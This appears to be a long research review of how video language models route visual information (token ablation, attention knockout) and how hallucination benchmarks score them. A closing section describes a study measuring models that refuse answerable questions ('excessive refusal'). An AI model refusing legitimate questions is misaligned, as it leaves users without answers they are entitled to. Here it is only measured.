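The figures are the accuracy remaining from a starting point of 100%. For LLaVA-NeXT-V, replacing the object's tokens left 17.3% of the open answers correct, while replacing about three times as many random tokens left 89.3% correct. LLaVA-OneVision depended on the object's tokens much less. For its video version, 60.8% of the open answers were still correct, and about half were when the replaced area grew by two rings of patches. LLaVA-OneVision uses a different vision encoder, which may spread information about an object further across the frame, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

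### How much of the drop is built in

Accuracy starts at 100% because Zhang and colleagues kept only samples that the model answered correctly from the original frames and incorrectly when noise covered the object. This filter removed questions that the model could answer from context or from the language prior, which makes a large drop in accuracy much more likely.

Suppose a model answers 800 questions correctly, and 500 of them correctly even with the object covered. The filter keeps the other 300. If replacing the object's tokens makes 82.7% of these answers wrong, as in LLaVA-NeXT-V, the model loses 248 answers. If the 500 excluded answers would stay correct after the same replacement, the loss is 248 out of 800, or 31%. So we can't infer how often a model relies on an object's tokens in ordinary use from the 17.3% of filtered answers that stay correct. The excluded questions are arguably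 more interesting for studying hallucination, because in them the model names an object it can't see.

The filter doesn't guarantee the whole result, though. Noise hides the object before the vision encoder processes the frame, whereas token ablation replaces the object's tokens afterwards, when the encoder may already have spread information about it widely across other patches. A model could then fail when the object is covered but succeed when its tokens are replaced. This seems to happen often in LLaVA-OneVision-V and rarely in LLaVA-NeXT, so the filter alone doesn't explain the finding that LLaVA-NeXT keeps most of the information it needs in or near the object's own patches.

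The random-token control also rules out the possibility that replacing any several hundred tokens would break the model. If the four frames took 576 tokens each, 900 random tokens are 39% of the visual input and would include about 119 of the object's 304. LLaVA-NeXT-V could apparently lose that many of the object's tokens and still answer nearly nine in ten questions, so those tokens must be fairly redundant with one another.

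One weakness of the random-token control is that its tokens are scattered and mostly keep some intact neighbours, while an object's tokens form solid blocks. It would be fairer to replace a background block of the same size and shape.

In the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B models, replacing random tokens greatly reduced accuracy in two of the four tests. Replacing 100 random tokens cut accuracy to 54% on the image version's open questions and to 30% on the video version's yes/no questions. On those yes/no questions, accuracy fell to 12% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the object's tokens, and to 2% when they replaced just 13 "register" tokens, which have unusually long vectors and may store information about the whole frame. They describe the 34B results as closely mirroring those of the smaller models, which seems right for the other two tests. On the image version's yes/no questions, accuracy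 was 97% after replacing 900 random tokens and 30% after replacing the object's tokens. On the video version's open questions, the figures were 78% and 15%. In the two tests where replacing random tokens did heavy damage, much of the damage may come from the replacement vector.

### When the object's own tokens matter less

The yes/no questions are this experiment's closest test of how a model answers about an absent object. With the object's tokens gone, LLaVA-NeXT-V still answered "yes" 62.3% of the time when asked whether the object was in the video. This could reflect a bias toward "yes", which was always the right answer, or information about the object left in other tokens. Leftover information is the likelier explanation if the noise filter also applied to the yes/no questions, because the model would then have already answered "no" when noise covered the object.

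How much an object's tokens matter also depends on the question. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used still images of two objects and asked either for a box around one of them, the target, or for the relation between the two, such as "left of" or "behind". When they replaced the target's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its score for drawing the box fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%.

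Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs only the rough layout to judge the relation. That may be right, but the ablation could also reveal the object's position. A block of average vectors beside a cup still marks where something was, and a model that can detect the block could answer "left of" without identifying the object. Accuracy fell further, to 89.7%, when the replaced area included a ring of surrounding patches. The changes in LLaVA-1.5-7B were equally small, but its accuracy on these four-option questions started at 24.8%, about what guessing would give, so it had little room to fall.

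### Writing the object's name in its place

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the object's visual tokens with its written name. Where the frames had shown a towel, the language model received the embedded word "towel". Accuracy on the open questions was 82.9% with the name, compared with as low as 17% with the average vector.

They take this to mean that a name is a clearer signal than the visual tokens, which may be noisy. The comparison with the average vector doesn't support that, since the original visual tokens gave 100% accuracy on the same filtered samples. A simpler reading is that the model copied the word. If the question is "Which object did the person throw?" and "towel" is the only object name in the input, a model could easily answer "towel" without using any information about the throw. Putting the name in another position, such as on a patch of wall, would help distinguish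 these readings. If accuracy stayed at 83%, the word's position in the scene would hardly matter.

A wrong name in the same place might well mislead the model, since there is other evidence that models follow text when it conflicts with a picture. *Words or Vision* (2025) found this tendency, which it called "blind faith in text", in many models, and more strongly in open ones. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) attributes most of it to the text usually being the stronger evidence, though a bias towards one kind of input can add to the effect or offset it. For example, a clean word would be stronger evidence than a few blurred patches.

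The test suggests that the language model can often answer correctly once it has the object's identity in a clear form, so some hallucinations may start with the information in the visual tokens. If the model simply copies the word, it may also use a name that the frames don't support. A false-premise question supplies such a name, as when "What colour is the car?" is asked about a video that shows no car. The parallel is only suggestive, because the word is then in the question rather than the visual tokens, and a model could learn to treat the two differently.

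### Tracing, frame order and attention heads

To see in which layers object names emerge, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the video tokens and measured the share of tokens whose top word was the correct object. The share stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply later. It was highest around layers 25 to 30 in LLaVA-NeXT and 20 to 25 in LLaVA-OneVision. They conclude that the meaning itself emerges late. The late rise could equally be an effect of the logit lens, since LatentLens found meaningful descriptions in still images from the first layer onward.

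In one example, a person stands up, and the words at a single patch position change from ones related to "sitting" in the early frames to "standing" in the later ones. Zhang and colleagues present this as tracking an action over time, but each frame by itself shows a person sitting or standing. They also reordered the frames, which is a more direct way to look for an effect of time because the content of each frame stays the same. If a word moves with its frame, it probably came from that frame alone.

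They also used attention knockout, which blocks one token from attending to others. When they blocked the final token from attending to the object's tokens in every layer, LLaVA-NeXT-V kept 68% of its accuracy, compared with 17.3% when they removed the content of the object's tokens. Some information about the object must therefore reach the answer through other tokens.

In their last intervention, they tried to improve the model by amplifying attention heads that put enough weight on the video and spread it over a long stretch of time. The gain was at most 2.4 points on *TempCompass* (2024), a benchmark on actions, speed, direction, changes in appearance and the order of events. LLaVA-OneVision-I got worse when they amplified heads in layers 15 to 30. In a control experiment with 16 frames, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.2% when they amplified the selected heads and fell to 73.2% when they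 amplified random ones, so the choice of heads seems to matter, although the effect is small.

One of the corrected hallucinations was about the timing of events. A split-screen video showed an apple drying out on one side and a large wave on the other, and Qwen2.5-VL answered that the wave came after the apple. With the selected heads amplified, it answered that the two happened at the same time.

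## Blocking attention between frames, question and answer

*Attention knockout* prevents one group of tokens from attending to another in chosen layers. It leaves the tokens as they are, whereas token ablation changes what the visual tokens contain. If blocking the question tokens from attending to the frame tokens changes the answer, the answer depended on information passing from the frames to the question tokens.

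Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed the method on text in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". When they blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens ("Beats Music" here) in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct continuation fell by up to 60%.

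*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) shows why looking only at which tokens get the most attention can mislead. In a model that takes both sound and video, the final position's attention to the video jumps at layer 31 and stays high, but blocking that attention in layers 31 to 35 left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%.

### The calculation

At each layer, position t scores every position s that it can read, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Knockout works through a mask value M, which the layer adds to each score:

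weight(t, s) = softmax(q_t · k_s / √d + M(t, s))

The layer computes the vectors q_t and k_s from the two hidden states, and d is their dimension. M is normally 0 wherever the causal mask allows attention. To block a link, researchers set M to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly 0.

Suppose the final position scores a visual token at 2, a question token at 1 and itself at 0. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the visual token changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Knockout therefore removes one link and also strengthens the remaining ones, here by a factor of three.

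Blocking a single layer often does little, because the information can move in the next layer instead. Researchers therefore block a window of several consecutive layers, slide it through the model, and measure the effect on the original answer at each step:

change = 100 × (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

If the probability of "red" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the relative change is −25%, the same as for a fall from 0.20 to 0.15. In the first case "red" is still the most likely answer, so a large change in probability doesn't always mean a different answer.

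### A forerunner on still images

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photos. They first blocked attention from the words of the answer to the image, so visual information could reach the answer only through the words of the request, "describe the image". A language model then compared the objects in the new and original descriptions, giving an F1 score, which is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

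The average score was 0.4. In one example, the model described a person in military uniform with a white cap and a smartphone as a person in a dark outfit with a black cap. Apparently, the gist had passed through the request and the model had made up plausible details.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the request from attending to the image, the score was 0, even though the answer could still attend to the image directly. The model apologised repeatedly or replied that it couldn't see images. These replies may reflect an unfamiliar internal state rather than missing visual information, so the 0 probably exaggerates how much depends on the request. The middle layers mattered most. With access to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the model scored 0.75 to 0.81, close to the judge's scores when little or nothing was blocked.

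### From frame to frame, then to the question

Kim, Kim and Han (2025) applied knockout to video in *Map the Flow*. They tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model, on 874,000 video samples and gave it eight frames of 144 tokens each. They took questions from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that discourages answers based on a single frame, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time.

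They found that information moves first from earlier frames to later ones, then from the frames to the question's words, and then from those words to the final position. This order is clearest in their 13-billion-parameter version, on questions whose options are two opposite actions. Blocking attention between frames had its largest effects in layers 6 to 15, where the answer's probability fell by about 11%. Blocking attention from the question to the frames caused its largest drop, 29.1%, in layers 11 to 15. Blocking attention from the final position to the question caused its largest drop, 28.4%, in layers 21 to 25.

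In the 7B model, they also blocked all attention across frames in half of the layers at once, and counted how many of the correct answers became wrong:

| Task | Example question | Options | First half blocked | Second half blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene transition | How do the scenes change? | 2 | −18.0 | −0.8 |
| Action sequence | What did the person do first? | 2 | −20.2 | −0.7 |
| Action antonym | Which action is it: putting a jacket on or taking it off? | 2 | −24.1 | −0.5 |
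| Moving direction | Which way does the grey cube move? | 4 | −44.8 | −1.7 |
| Object count | How many metal objects are moving at the start? | 4 | −60.8 | −1.2 |

The figures are percentage points lost from a starting accuracy of 100%. Part of the spread comes from the number of options, since a model that guessed would still get half of the answers right with two options and a quarter with four. Scene transition, with two options, therefore lost 18 of about 50 possible points, and object count, with four, lost 61 of 75. Object count still depends much more on attention across frames, but the gap is narrower than it looks in the raw figures.

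When attention between frames was blocked, the model still answered fluently but hallucinated events. It said a purple sphere moved left when it had moved right, and that a person sat down on a chair when they had stood up. These errors appeared even though the question's words could still attend to every frame.

The original image model was mostly unaffected when Kim and colleagues blocked attention across its frames. They conclude that video training makes a model depend on this attention, which seems likely. However, some of the image model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which don't depend on attention across frames.

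### The words that take in the video

Within the question, the final position drew information mostly from the tokens of the correct option, such as "Wear jacket", and very little from the rest. Information from the video reached that option by different routes depending on the task. For the two action tasks and scene transitions, it mainly passed directly from the frames to the option's tokens. For moving direction and object count, it passed first to the words that named the object and then to the option.

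Kim and colleagues also used the logit lens on the visual tokens of the 13B model. They counted 19 spatial words, such as "door" and "table", and 13 temporal words, such as "open" and "sit". Spatial words appeared in very early layers. Temporal words appeared from the middle layers onward, mostly at positions where spatial words had not appeared. This fits the idea that the model identifies things first and events later. But, as with "sitting" and "standing" in *CircuitProbe*, many of the "temporal" words could come from single frames.

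Information takes a different route when there are no answer options. In sentence-completion questions, such as "The gray cube moves to the …", video and text came together mainly at the final position. In longer answers, the model also drew on the verbs it had already written. As the number of verbs grew from one to three, the next verb depended more on the answer so far and less on information taken directly from the video or the question. This could help an early mistake spread. If the model has wrongly written that a boy "swings a bat", the next verb may follow from the bat rather than from the frames. However, the positions of the earlier verbs also receive information directly from the video, so the next verb doesn't depend on text alone.

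### Keeping 42% of the links

Knockout on correctly answered questions can show that a route matters, but not that it is enough. Kim and colleagues therefore kept only the useful links and tested the model on whole benchmarks, including questions it had answered wrongly. Frames could attend to each other in layers 6 to 15, the question could attend to the frames in layers 6 to 20, and the final position could attend to the question in layers 16 to 25. The final position could never attend to the frames directly. This left 10.8 million of 25.7 million attention links, or 42%.

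With the selected links blocked, accuracy on TVBench was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the intact model. Blocking the same share of links at random lowered it to 40.1%. On TOMATO, another benchmark of temporal reasoning, accuracy was 29.2% with the selected links blocked, 30.2% for the intact model and 23.1% with random blocking. Three other models gave similar results, and VideoLLaMA3-7B improved on TVBench, from 55.2% to 57.2%.

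The result is good evidence that this route is enough for multiple-choice questions. The comparison with random blocking is less informative, because more than half of the deliberately removed links could not have affected the answer. The 1,152 visual tokens form 664,128 links among themselves in each layer. After layer 20, no other tokens could attend to them in this setup, so the roughly 8 million links among them in the last 12 layers could not affect the answer. Random blocking also removes links that the answer depends on. Moving the same pattern of cuts to other layers would have been a fairer comparison.

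### Where wrong answers go wrong

For questions the model got wrong, Kim and colleagues traced the probability of the wrong option. Information moved from the frames to the question, and from the question to the final position, much as it did for correct answers. They infer that the error usually begins before these steps, when the language model builds its representation of the video.

Blocking attention between frames split the errors into two groups. In one, the wrong option became less likely, so information passed between frames had been misleading. In the other, the wrong option became more likely, which the researchers attribute to a bias toward what single frames show. For example, a model might see a jacket half on and choose "Wear jacket" without using the order of the frames.

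The split alone is weak evidence for two distinct causes, because the probability has to go either down or up for any error. The similar later stages are more informative, though they come from only two tasks, action antonyms and moving direction. *Early video representation* here means the early layers of the language model, not the vision encoder. *SPOD* (2026) cites other studies that also suggest the language model may be what limits temporal reasoning.

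### What the final position reads

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) found a similar route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the TempCompass benchmark. They sampled eight frames, which this model merges into four, and blocked attention in five layers at a time. They measured the absolute change in the right answer's probability, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 counts as 20 percentage points rather than 25%.

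Blocking the final position from attending to the frames made almost no difference, while blocking it from attending to the question lowered scores by more than 40 points in two of the four task types. This contrast is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because without the question the final position also loses the options and the task itself, which would lower scores even for a model with no visual input. The stronger evidence is that blocking the question from attending to the frames lowered scores by up to about 10 points near layer 15, and blocking frames from attending to earlier frames lowered them by 4 to 6 points near layer 10.

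Shi and colleagues then let the question attend to only one of the four merged frames. On multiple-choice questions, the right answer lost more than 8 points when that was the first frame, but typically less than 2 when it was the last. This is because the causal mask lets only the last frame collect information from all the others. When they reversed the videos for yes/no questions, which flips the right answer, the pattern across frames flipped too. They take this as evidence that the last frame carries the order of events, not just more visual information.

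However, the last frame doesn't hold all the useful information. When the question tokens could attend only to that frame in layers 10 to 20, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.1%, and accuracy on NExT-QA fell from 75.1% to 71.9%. Removing all the frame tokens from layer 20 onward did not lower accuracy on either.

### Spatial, causal and temporal questions

In *From Vision to Language* (September 2026), Testa, Wong and colleagues tested which part of the prompt receives information from the video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 16 frames and two Italian descriptions that differ in one detail, such as whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. They used 1,600 pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal details. They blocked attention in every layer and checked which description the model gave the higher probability.

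In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking the whole user text from reading the video lowered accuracy by 11.75 points on spatial pairs and 15.5 on causal pairs. Removing the video lowered it by 13 and 19 points, so the block eliminated most of the video's benefit. Blocking only the instruction, "Choose the correct description", or only the model's response from reading the video changed accuracy by less than one point. The video therefore influenced the answer mainly through the two descriptions, which agrees with the role of the options in TVBench.

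Testa and colleagues also blocked individual kinds of words within the descriptions. Nouns were consistently among the most affected, while verbs mattered more for temporal pairs. Sentences often contain more nouns than verbs, so part of the difference may come from blocking more links. The larger role of verbs was also less pronounced when the researchers repeated the test on English translations.

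The temporal results reflect language more than video. The models ranked the right description higher only 43% and 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they could answer "A" or "B" instead, they reached 77% and 73%. Accuracy was lowest, at 13% and 17%, when the correct description used "while". Without the video, it was 12% and 25% for those descriptions. Apparently the language prior made those sentences unlikely whatever the frames showed.

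### Whether the frames need to read each other

One study seems to contradict this account. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, tested four 7B models with 32 frames on Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema. Blocking attention between frames in every layer barely lowered accuracy. Blocking attention within frames also had little effect, perhaps because the vision encoder had already mixed each frame's patches. Blocking attention from the text to the video lowered accuracy far more. They conclude that models rely mainly on attention from the text to retrieve relevant information from the frames, and much less on attention between frames.

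The four video studies differ in their questions and in how they score them:

| Study | Frames | Questions | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | TVBench, mostly about order and motion | Change in probability or accuracy on questions first answered correctly |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, merged into 4 | TempCompass, about temporal details | Difference in the right answer's probability |
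| Gou and colleagues | 32 | General video benchmarks | Accuracy on all questions |
| Testa and colleagues | 16 | Pairs of descriptions | Accuracy on all pairs |

The type of question explains part of the conflict. If a question asks what sport is on screen, the answer is available to the text tokens from any single frame. When Kim and colleagues tested Video-MME themselves, blocking attention between frames clearly hurt answers to questions about actions but had much less effect on questions about spatial details. The effect was also smaller on long videos. Question type can't explain the whole conflict, though, because MVBench includes tasks about motion and sequences of actions.

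The measured effect of a knockout also depends on which questions are scored. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 two-option questions right, and a knockout flips 20% of its answers, right and wrong alike. Then 120 right answers become wrong and 80 wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls by only 4 points, from 60% to 56%. A study that scored only the 600 questions the model originally got right would report a 20-point drop, from 100% to 80%.

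This kind of cancellation occurred when Testa and colleagues blocked the instruction tokens from attending to the video tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. About 131 of the 1,600 spatial answers flipped, but the number of correct answers changed by only one. In a test with five distractor images, *Back to the Question* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that a knockout fixes and the right answers that it breaks, so changes that cancel out in the total are still visible.

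The studies mostly measure different things, but they may still disagree to some extent, since their models also differ. Researchers could settle this by blocking attention between frames in the same model and scoring its answers to every TVBench question.

All four studies agree that the text tokens have to attend to the video tokens. Gou and colleagues found that this attention mattered little after about the first 60% of the layers, and that models with no access to the video kept between 48% and 70% of their normal accuracy. The 70% was for LongVA on Video-MME. If its normal accuracy is its published score of 52.6%, it would still answer about 37% of the questions correctly without the video, compared with 25% by guessing.

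### Backup routes

Knocking out a route that the model normally uses may not affect its answers, because the information can take another route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on still images, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. When they blocked the final position from attending to the image, the model named objects as accurately as before, which would normally suggest that the direct route doesn't matter.

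They then used *causal patching*, which replaces some hidden states with those from another image while the question stays the same. Suppose the original image shows a circle and the other shows a square. If they replace the question's hidden states and the model still answers "circle", it must be taking the answer from the image tokens. This happened in 100% of tests with drawn shapes and 97% with photos. For questions about where one object is relative to another, the answer instead followed the question's hidden states in 98% and 91% of tests. The model therefore normally named objects using the image tokens directly, but could use the question's hidden states when direct attention from the answer to the image was blocked.

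This matters for the video studies, where blocking the final position from reading the frames did almost nothing. That position may still normally read the frames for some answers. Salazar and colleagues also found that listing the possible answers made object naming rely more on the text route, so multiple-choice benchmarks probably make that route look more important than it is for ordinary questions. Backup routes may also help explain why knockout did less damage than token ablation in *CircuitProbe*.

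The layer numbers are approximate for a related reason. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention in only one layer at a time, the effects nearly disappeared. A window of nine layers gives clear effects, but it covers more than a quarter of a 32-layer model. Knockout also puts a model into states it may never reach on real input. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), some apparent compensation after an intervention in text models may be a side effect of this. Most of the video evidence comes from models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, and larger models may have more backup routes.

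Knockout also doesn't identify what information the blocked attention carried. Suppose a clip shows a red bicycle and no car, and the model answers "red" when a user asks for the car's colour. If blocking attention from the word "car" to the frames makes "red" less likely, the answer depended on the frames. But that attention may have carried the bicycle's colour, or only the fact that the scene is a street, with the language prior then supplying "red". Patching in hidden states from the same clip with a blue bicycle would help to separate these explanations. If the answer changed to "blue", the model had attributed the bicycle's colour to the absent car.

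## Asking models about things the video does not show

A model can correctly deny that something is in a video and then answer a question about it anyway. In an example from *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a model shown a clip with no cat said no when asked whether there was one, but made up an answer when asked for the cat's breed. How often a model hallucinates therefore depends heavily on the form of the question, which is also the main difference between hallucination benchmarks.

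### Test designs

One common design pairs a yes/no question whose correct answer is yes with one whose correct answer is no. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 1,000 such pairs from 948 videos for *VideoHallucer*. They call the first the *basic question* and the second the *hallucinated question*. For a video that shows a guitar but no violin, a pair might be "Is there a guitar in the video?" and "Is there a violin in the video?" Annotators picked absent objects that look like something in the video, which makes the hallucinated question harder than one about an object that looks like nothing in it.

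Other tests use a familiar setting to mislead the model. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes *EventHallusion*, which tests whether models report an event only because the scene suggests it. A question about a shot of an empty kitchen might be "Is someone cooking?" The survey also covers *VideoHallu*, a benchmark of generated videos that defy expectations, such as one in which a watermelon stays whole after being shot. A model that relies on its language prior may answer that the watermelon burst.

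Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the video. *VidHalluc* pairs real videos that have a similar overall meaning, and some of its questions are about the order of events, such as "Did the person chop the onion before heating the pan?" In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that two real videos usually also differ in background and camera movement, so a wrong answer may have little to do with the action being tested.

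The benchmark VidPair-Halluc uses pairs of generated videos with nearly identical backgrounds. A woman might fold a dress in one video and choose a dress in the other, so "Does the woman fold the dress?" has a different answer for each. GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, leaving a slot for the detail that changes. An image model then produced the opening pictures, and a video model generated each clip from the last frame of the previous clip. For questions about order, the researchers reversed the whole video. In pairs with the same background, the opening frames had an average similarity of 0.94, as measured with the encoder DINOv2, compared with 0.21 for random pairs.

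Some questions, such as the one about the cat's breed, have no right answer, and the model should refuse and explain why. Finally, *ARGUS* has the model describe the video. It penalizes unsupported claims and omissions separately, because a model penalized only for unsupported claims could do well by writing almost nothing.

### Why the questions come in pairs

Suppose a test pairs each question whose right answer is "yes" with one whose right answer is "no". A model that always answers yes gets 50% of the questions right without using the video. Wang and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both questions right, so this model scores 0%.

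More generally, suppose a model ignores both the question and the video and answers yes with probability p. Its expected scores are

single questions = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = 50%

pairs = p × (1 − p)

The single-question score is 50% whatever p is. The pair score is highest, at 25%, when the model guesses at random (p = ½).

| Model | Basic right | Hallucinated right | Both right | Exactly one right |
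|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 92.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 90.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B | 62.5% | 60.9% | 32.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 74.2% | 53.3% | 42.7% |
| Humans | 90.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 8.8% |

The last column follows from the other three. Video-ChatGPT has a strong *yes-bias*, meaning it tends to answer yes whatever the video shows. Its average over the two kinds of question is 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but its pair score is far below the 25% that guessing would give. Eight of the ten open 7-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 25% on pairs.

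Scoring questions in pairs also reveals a problem that a measure of yes-bias misses. Wang and colleagues compared how often each model answered yes with how often yes was right. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO the difference was only −4 percentage points, but the model got exactly one question right in 59.4% of pairs, more than random guessing would produce. In most of these pairs it must have given the same answer to both questions. It seems to have answered yes for some videos and no for others, largely regardless of which object or event the question named.

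The bias measure can also mislead when a model answers neither yes nor no. VideoChat2 answered yes 24 points less often than it should have, and Wang and colleagues describe it as leaning toward no. However, their figures imply that only about 26% of its replies to hallucinated questions were "no" and 22% were "yes". About half were neither, so the low rate of yes answers may reflect trouble with the answer format more than a bias toward no.

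### Objects, order and scenes

Results vary a lot by type of content. These are pair scores on VideoHallucer, where guessing would give 25%:

| What the false question gets wrong | PLLaVA-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object or a relation between objects | 60% | 51.5% | 52% |
| The timing, order or length of events | 23.5% | 28% | 18.5% |
| A detail such as a count, written text or the scene | 57% | 38% | 53.5% |
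| A fact that is true but not in the video | 9.5% | 14% | 16.5% |
| A claim that contradicts general knowledge | 40.5% | 28.5% | 48.5% |

Questions about objects were the easiest, and many of them can be answered from a single frame. When Wang and colleagues gave the image model LLaVA-1.5 only the middle frame, it scored 61.5% on questions about objects and relations, slightly more than PLLaVA scored with several frames. All three models scored close to chance or below it on questions about timing. A typical pair of timing questions asks whether an event happens at the beginning of the video and then whether it happens at the end. A model that recognizes the event but not when it happens will tend to answer yes to both.

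The last two rows are the best evidence in this benchmark about the language prior. They use the same videos and basic questions, and differ only in the hallucinated question. For the true-but-absent questions about instructional videos, Wang and colleagues cut out a final step and asked whether the viewer should do it "based on the video". The step belongs to the task, so a model relying on general knowledge would tend to answer yes. In the last row, such a model would tend to answer no, which is correct, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rises from 16.5% to 48.5%. Much of that gain probably comes from what the model already knew about cooking or computer science rather than from the video. Pairing the questions therefore prevents a model from scoring by always answering yes, but a model can still score by guessing well from the wording.

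The survey describes *NOAH*, which inserts a contradictory clip into a video to test whether the model ignores it and reports what would fit the surrounding story. *ELV-Halluc* tests whether a model moves an object or action from one part of a long video to another. The survey lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 66.8% on NOAH and 53.1% on ELV-Halluc, and GPT-4o at 91.9% on EventHallusion and 81.2% on VidHalluc. These benchmarks use different formats, so the scores don't show which kind of scene is hardest. The survey's "representative best" scores also aren't always the highest reported. For VideoHallucer it lists Gemini 1.5 at 37.8%, although Wang and colleagues reported 53.3% for GPT-4o.

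### Characters, actions and the number of frames

*MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has three groups of questions about clips from a television series: objects, people's appearance, and actions or dialogue. Each group has both yes/no and four-option questions. The best models did well on the object questions. LLaVA-Video-72B got 90.3% of the yes/no ones right and GPT-4o got 92.6%. These questions are probably easier than VideoHallucer's, because the absent objects come from other kinds of places. For a clip of a restaurant, the question might be "Is a bed present in this video?", and a model could answer no just by recognizing the restaurant.

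Questions about people were harder, especially when they included fine details such as collars and pockets. Even the top models scored below 70% on the most detailed four-option questions about the longest clips. Questions about actions were hardest when the false option described a similar action or swapped who did what. For example, the video might show a man walking into the room while a woman opens a bottle, and the question might reverse their roles. Models were also much worse at identifying which of several people on screen was speaking than at rejecting a speaker who wasn't in the clip.

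Extra frames help with actions. LLaVA-Video-7B got 60.1% of the four-option action questions right with one frame from the middle of the action, and 82.3% with 32 frames. For objects, the effect depends on the model. With a full clip instead of the frame that showed the object best, LLaVA-Video-7B improved from 83.7% to 90.6% on yes/no questions, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B fell from 85.7% to 63.0%. Frames from unrelated moments can also lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA-Video-7B about a person's appearance, it scored 78.8% with four consecutive frames and 70.7% with four frames spread over the whole video.

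### Token compression and model size

Yang and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to detail lost in token compression. LLaMA-VID-13B, which compresses each frame heavily, scored 80.1% on yes/no questions about objects and 54.2% on four-option ones. LLaVA-Video-7B, which compresses less, scored 90.6% and 92.1%. This fits their explanation, but the models also differ in their language models and training data. Running one model with several levels of pooling would be a better test. Yang and colleagues also suggest that results on fine details are poor because training captions rarely describe people closely.

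A larger language model made almost no difference on object questions. LLaVA-Video-72B scored 90.3% and 92.3% in the two formats, about the same as the 7B version. But the larger models did clearly better on detailed questions about people in long clips. One possible reason is that any reasonably good model can recognize a bottle, but linking a collar, a pair of glasses and a shirt colour to one person across many frames takes more capacity.

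### What the answer format hides

The question format can greatly affect a model's score. On MESH's object questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B scored 81.4% with four options but 63.0% in the yes/no format. It answered yes to 86.3% of the yes/no questions, although yes was right for only about 51%. These figures imply that it answered yes to roughly three in four questions about absent objects and missed only about 2% of the objects that were present.

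The four-option format hides this fault because one of the options is always in the video. The model only has to rank that option above the other three, and never has to conclude that something is absent. A low yes/no score, however, might mean that the model can't tell a bed from a sofa, or only that it says yes too readily. The four-option result suggests that the model could usually tell the objects apart. Between one frame and 32, its four-option score fell by only 4 points while its yes/no score fell by almost 23, so the extra frames may have made it readier to say yes.

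Neither format measures how often a model invents things when it writes freely. Wang and colleagues compared VideoHallucer-style accuracy with the quality of LLaVA-1.5's captions for 100 still images. The correlation was 0.477 with a measure of how much of the image the caption covered, but only −0.139 with CHAIR, a measure of invented objects. They conclude that yes/no questions are a reliable alternative to scoring captions. The CHAIR result is weak support for that, since with 100 images a correlation of −0.139 could easily be chance. A model that does well on yes/no questions might still describe objects that aren't there.

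### Questions that have no answer

Yoon and colleagues made unanswerable questions by altering descriptions of real videos. Some descriptions have three parts, such as "police officer, looking at, pedestrians". If "cyclists" replaced "pedestrians", GPT-4 Turbo might write "What are the cyclists wearing?" and a model reply saying the question is unanswerable because the video shows no cyclists. The replacement always came from the same category, so that the false description stayed plausible. They also changed relations, such as "looking at", and made a third set of questions by swapping adjectives in ordinary captions, for example "red" for "blue".

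This gave 10,000 training questions of each type. People checked the 300 test questions but not the training ones, so some "unanswerable" training questions may have had answers. For example, a cyclist may have ridden past even if the description mentions only pedestrians. For balance, Yoon and colleagues added 30,000 answerable questions to the training set and 300 to the test set.

A reply to an unanswerable question counted as correct only if the model refused and gave the right reason. GPT-4o judged the replies. To measure what training changed, Yoon and colleagues compared each model's replies before and after:

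| Score | Questions included | Share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive refusal | Answerable, and answered correctly before | Refused afterwards |
| Permissiveness | Answerable, but refused before | Answered afterwards, rightly or wrongly |
| Discretion | Unanswerable, but not refused before | Refused afterwards, for any reason |

A model that refused every question would get a perfect discretion score, but its excessive refusal score would also be 100%. The excessive refusal score leaves out answerable questions that the model used to get wrong, so it doesn't count every unnecessary refusal.

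They also calculated an F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions:

F1 = 2C / (R + U)

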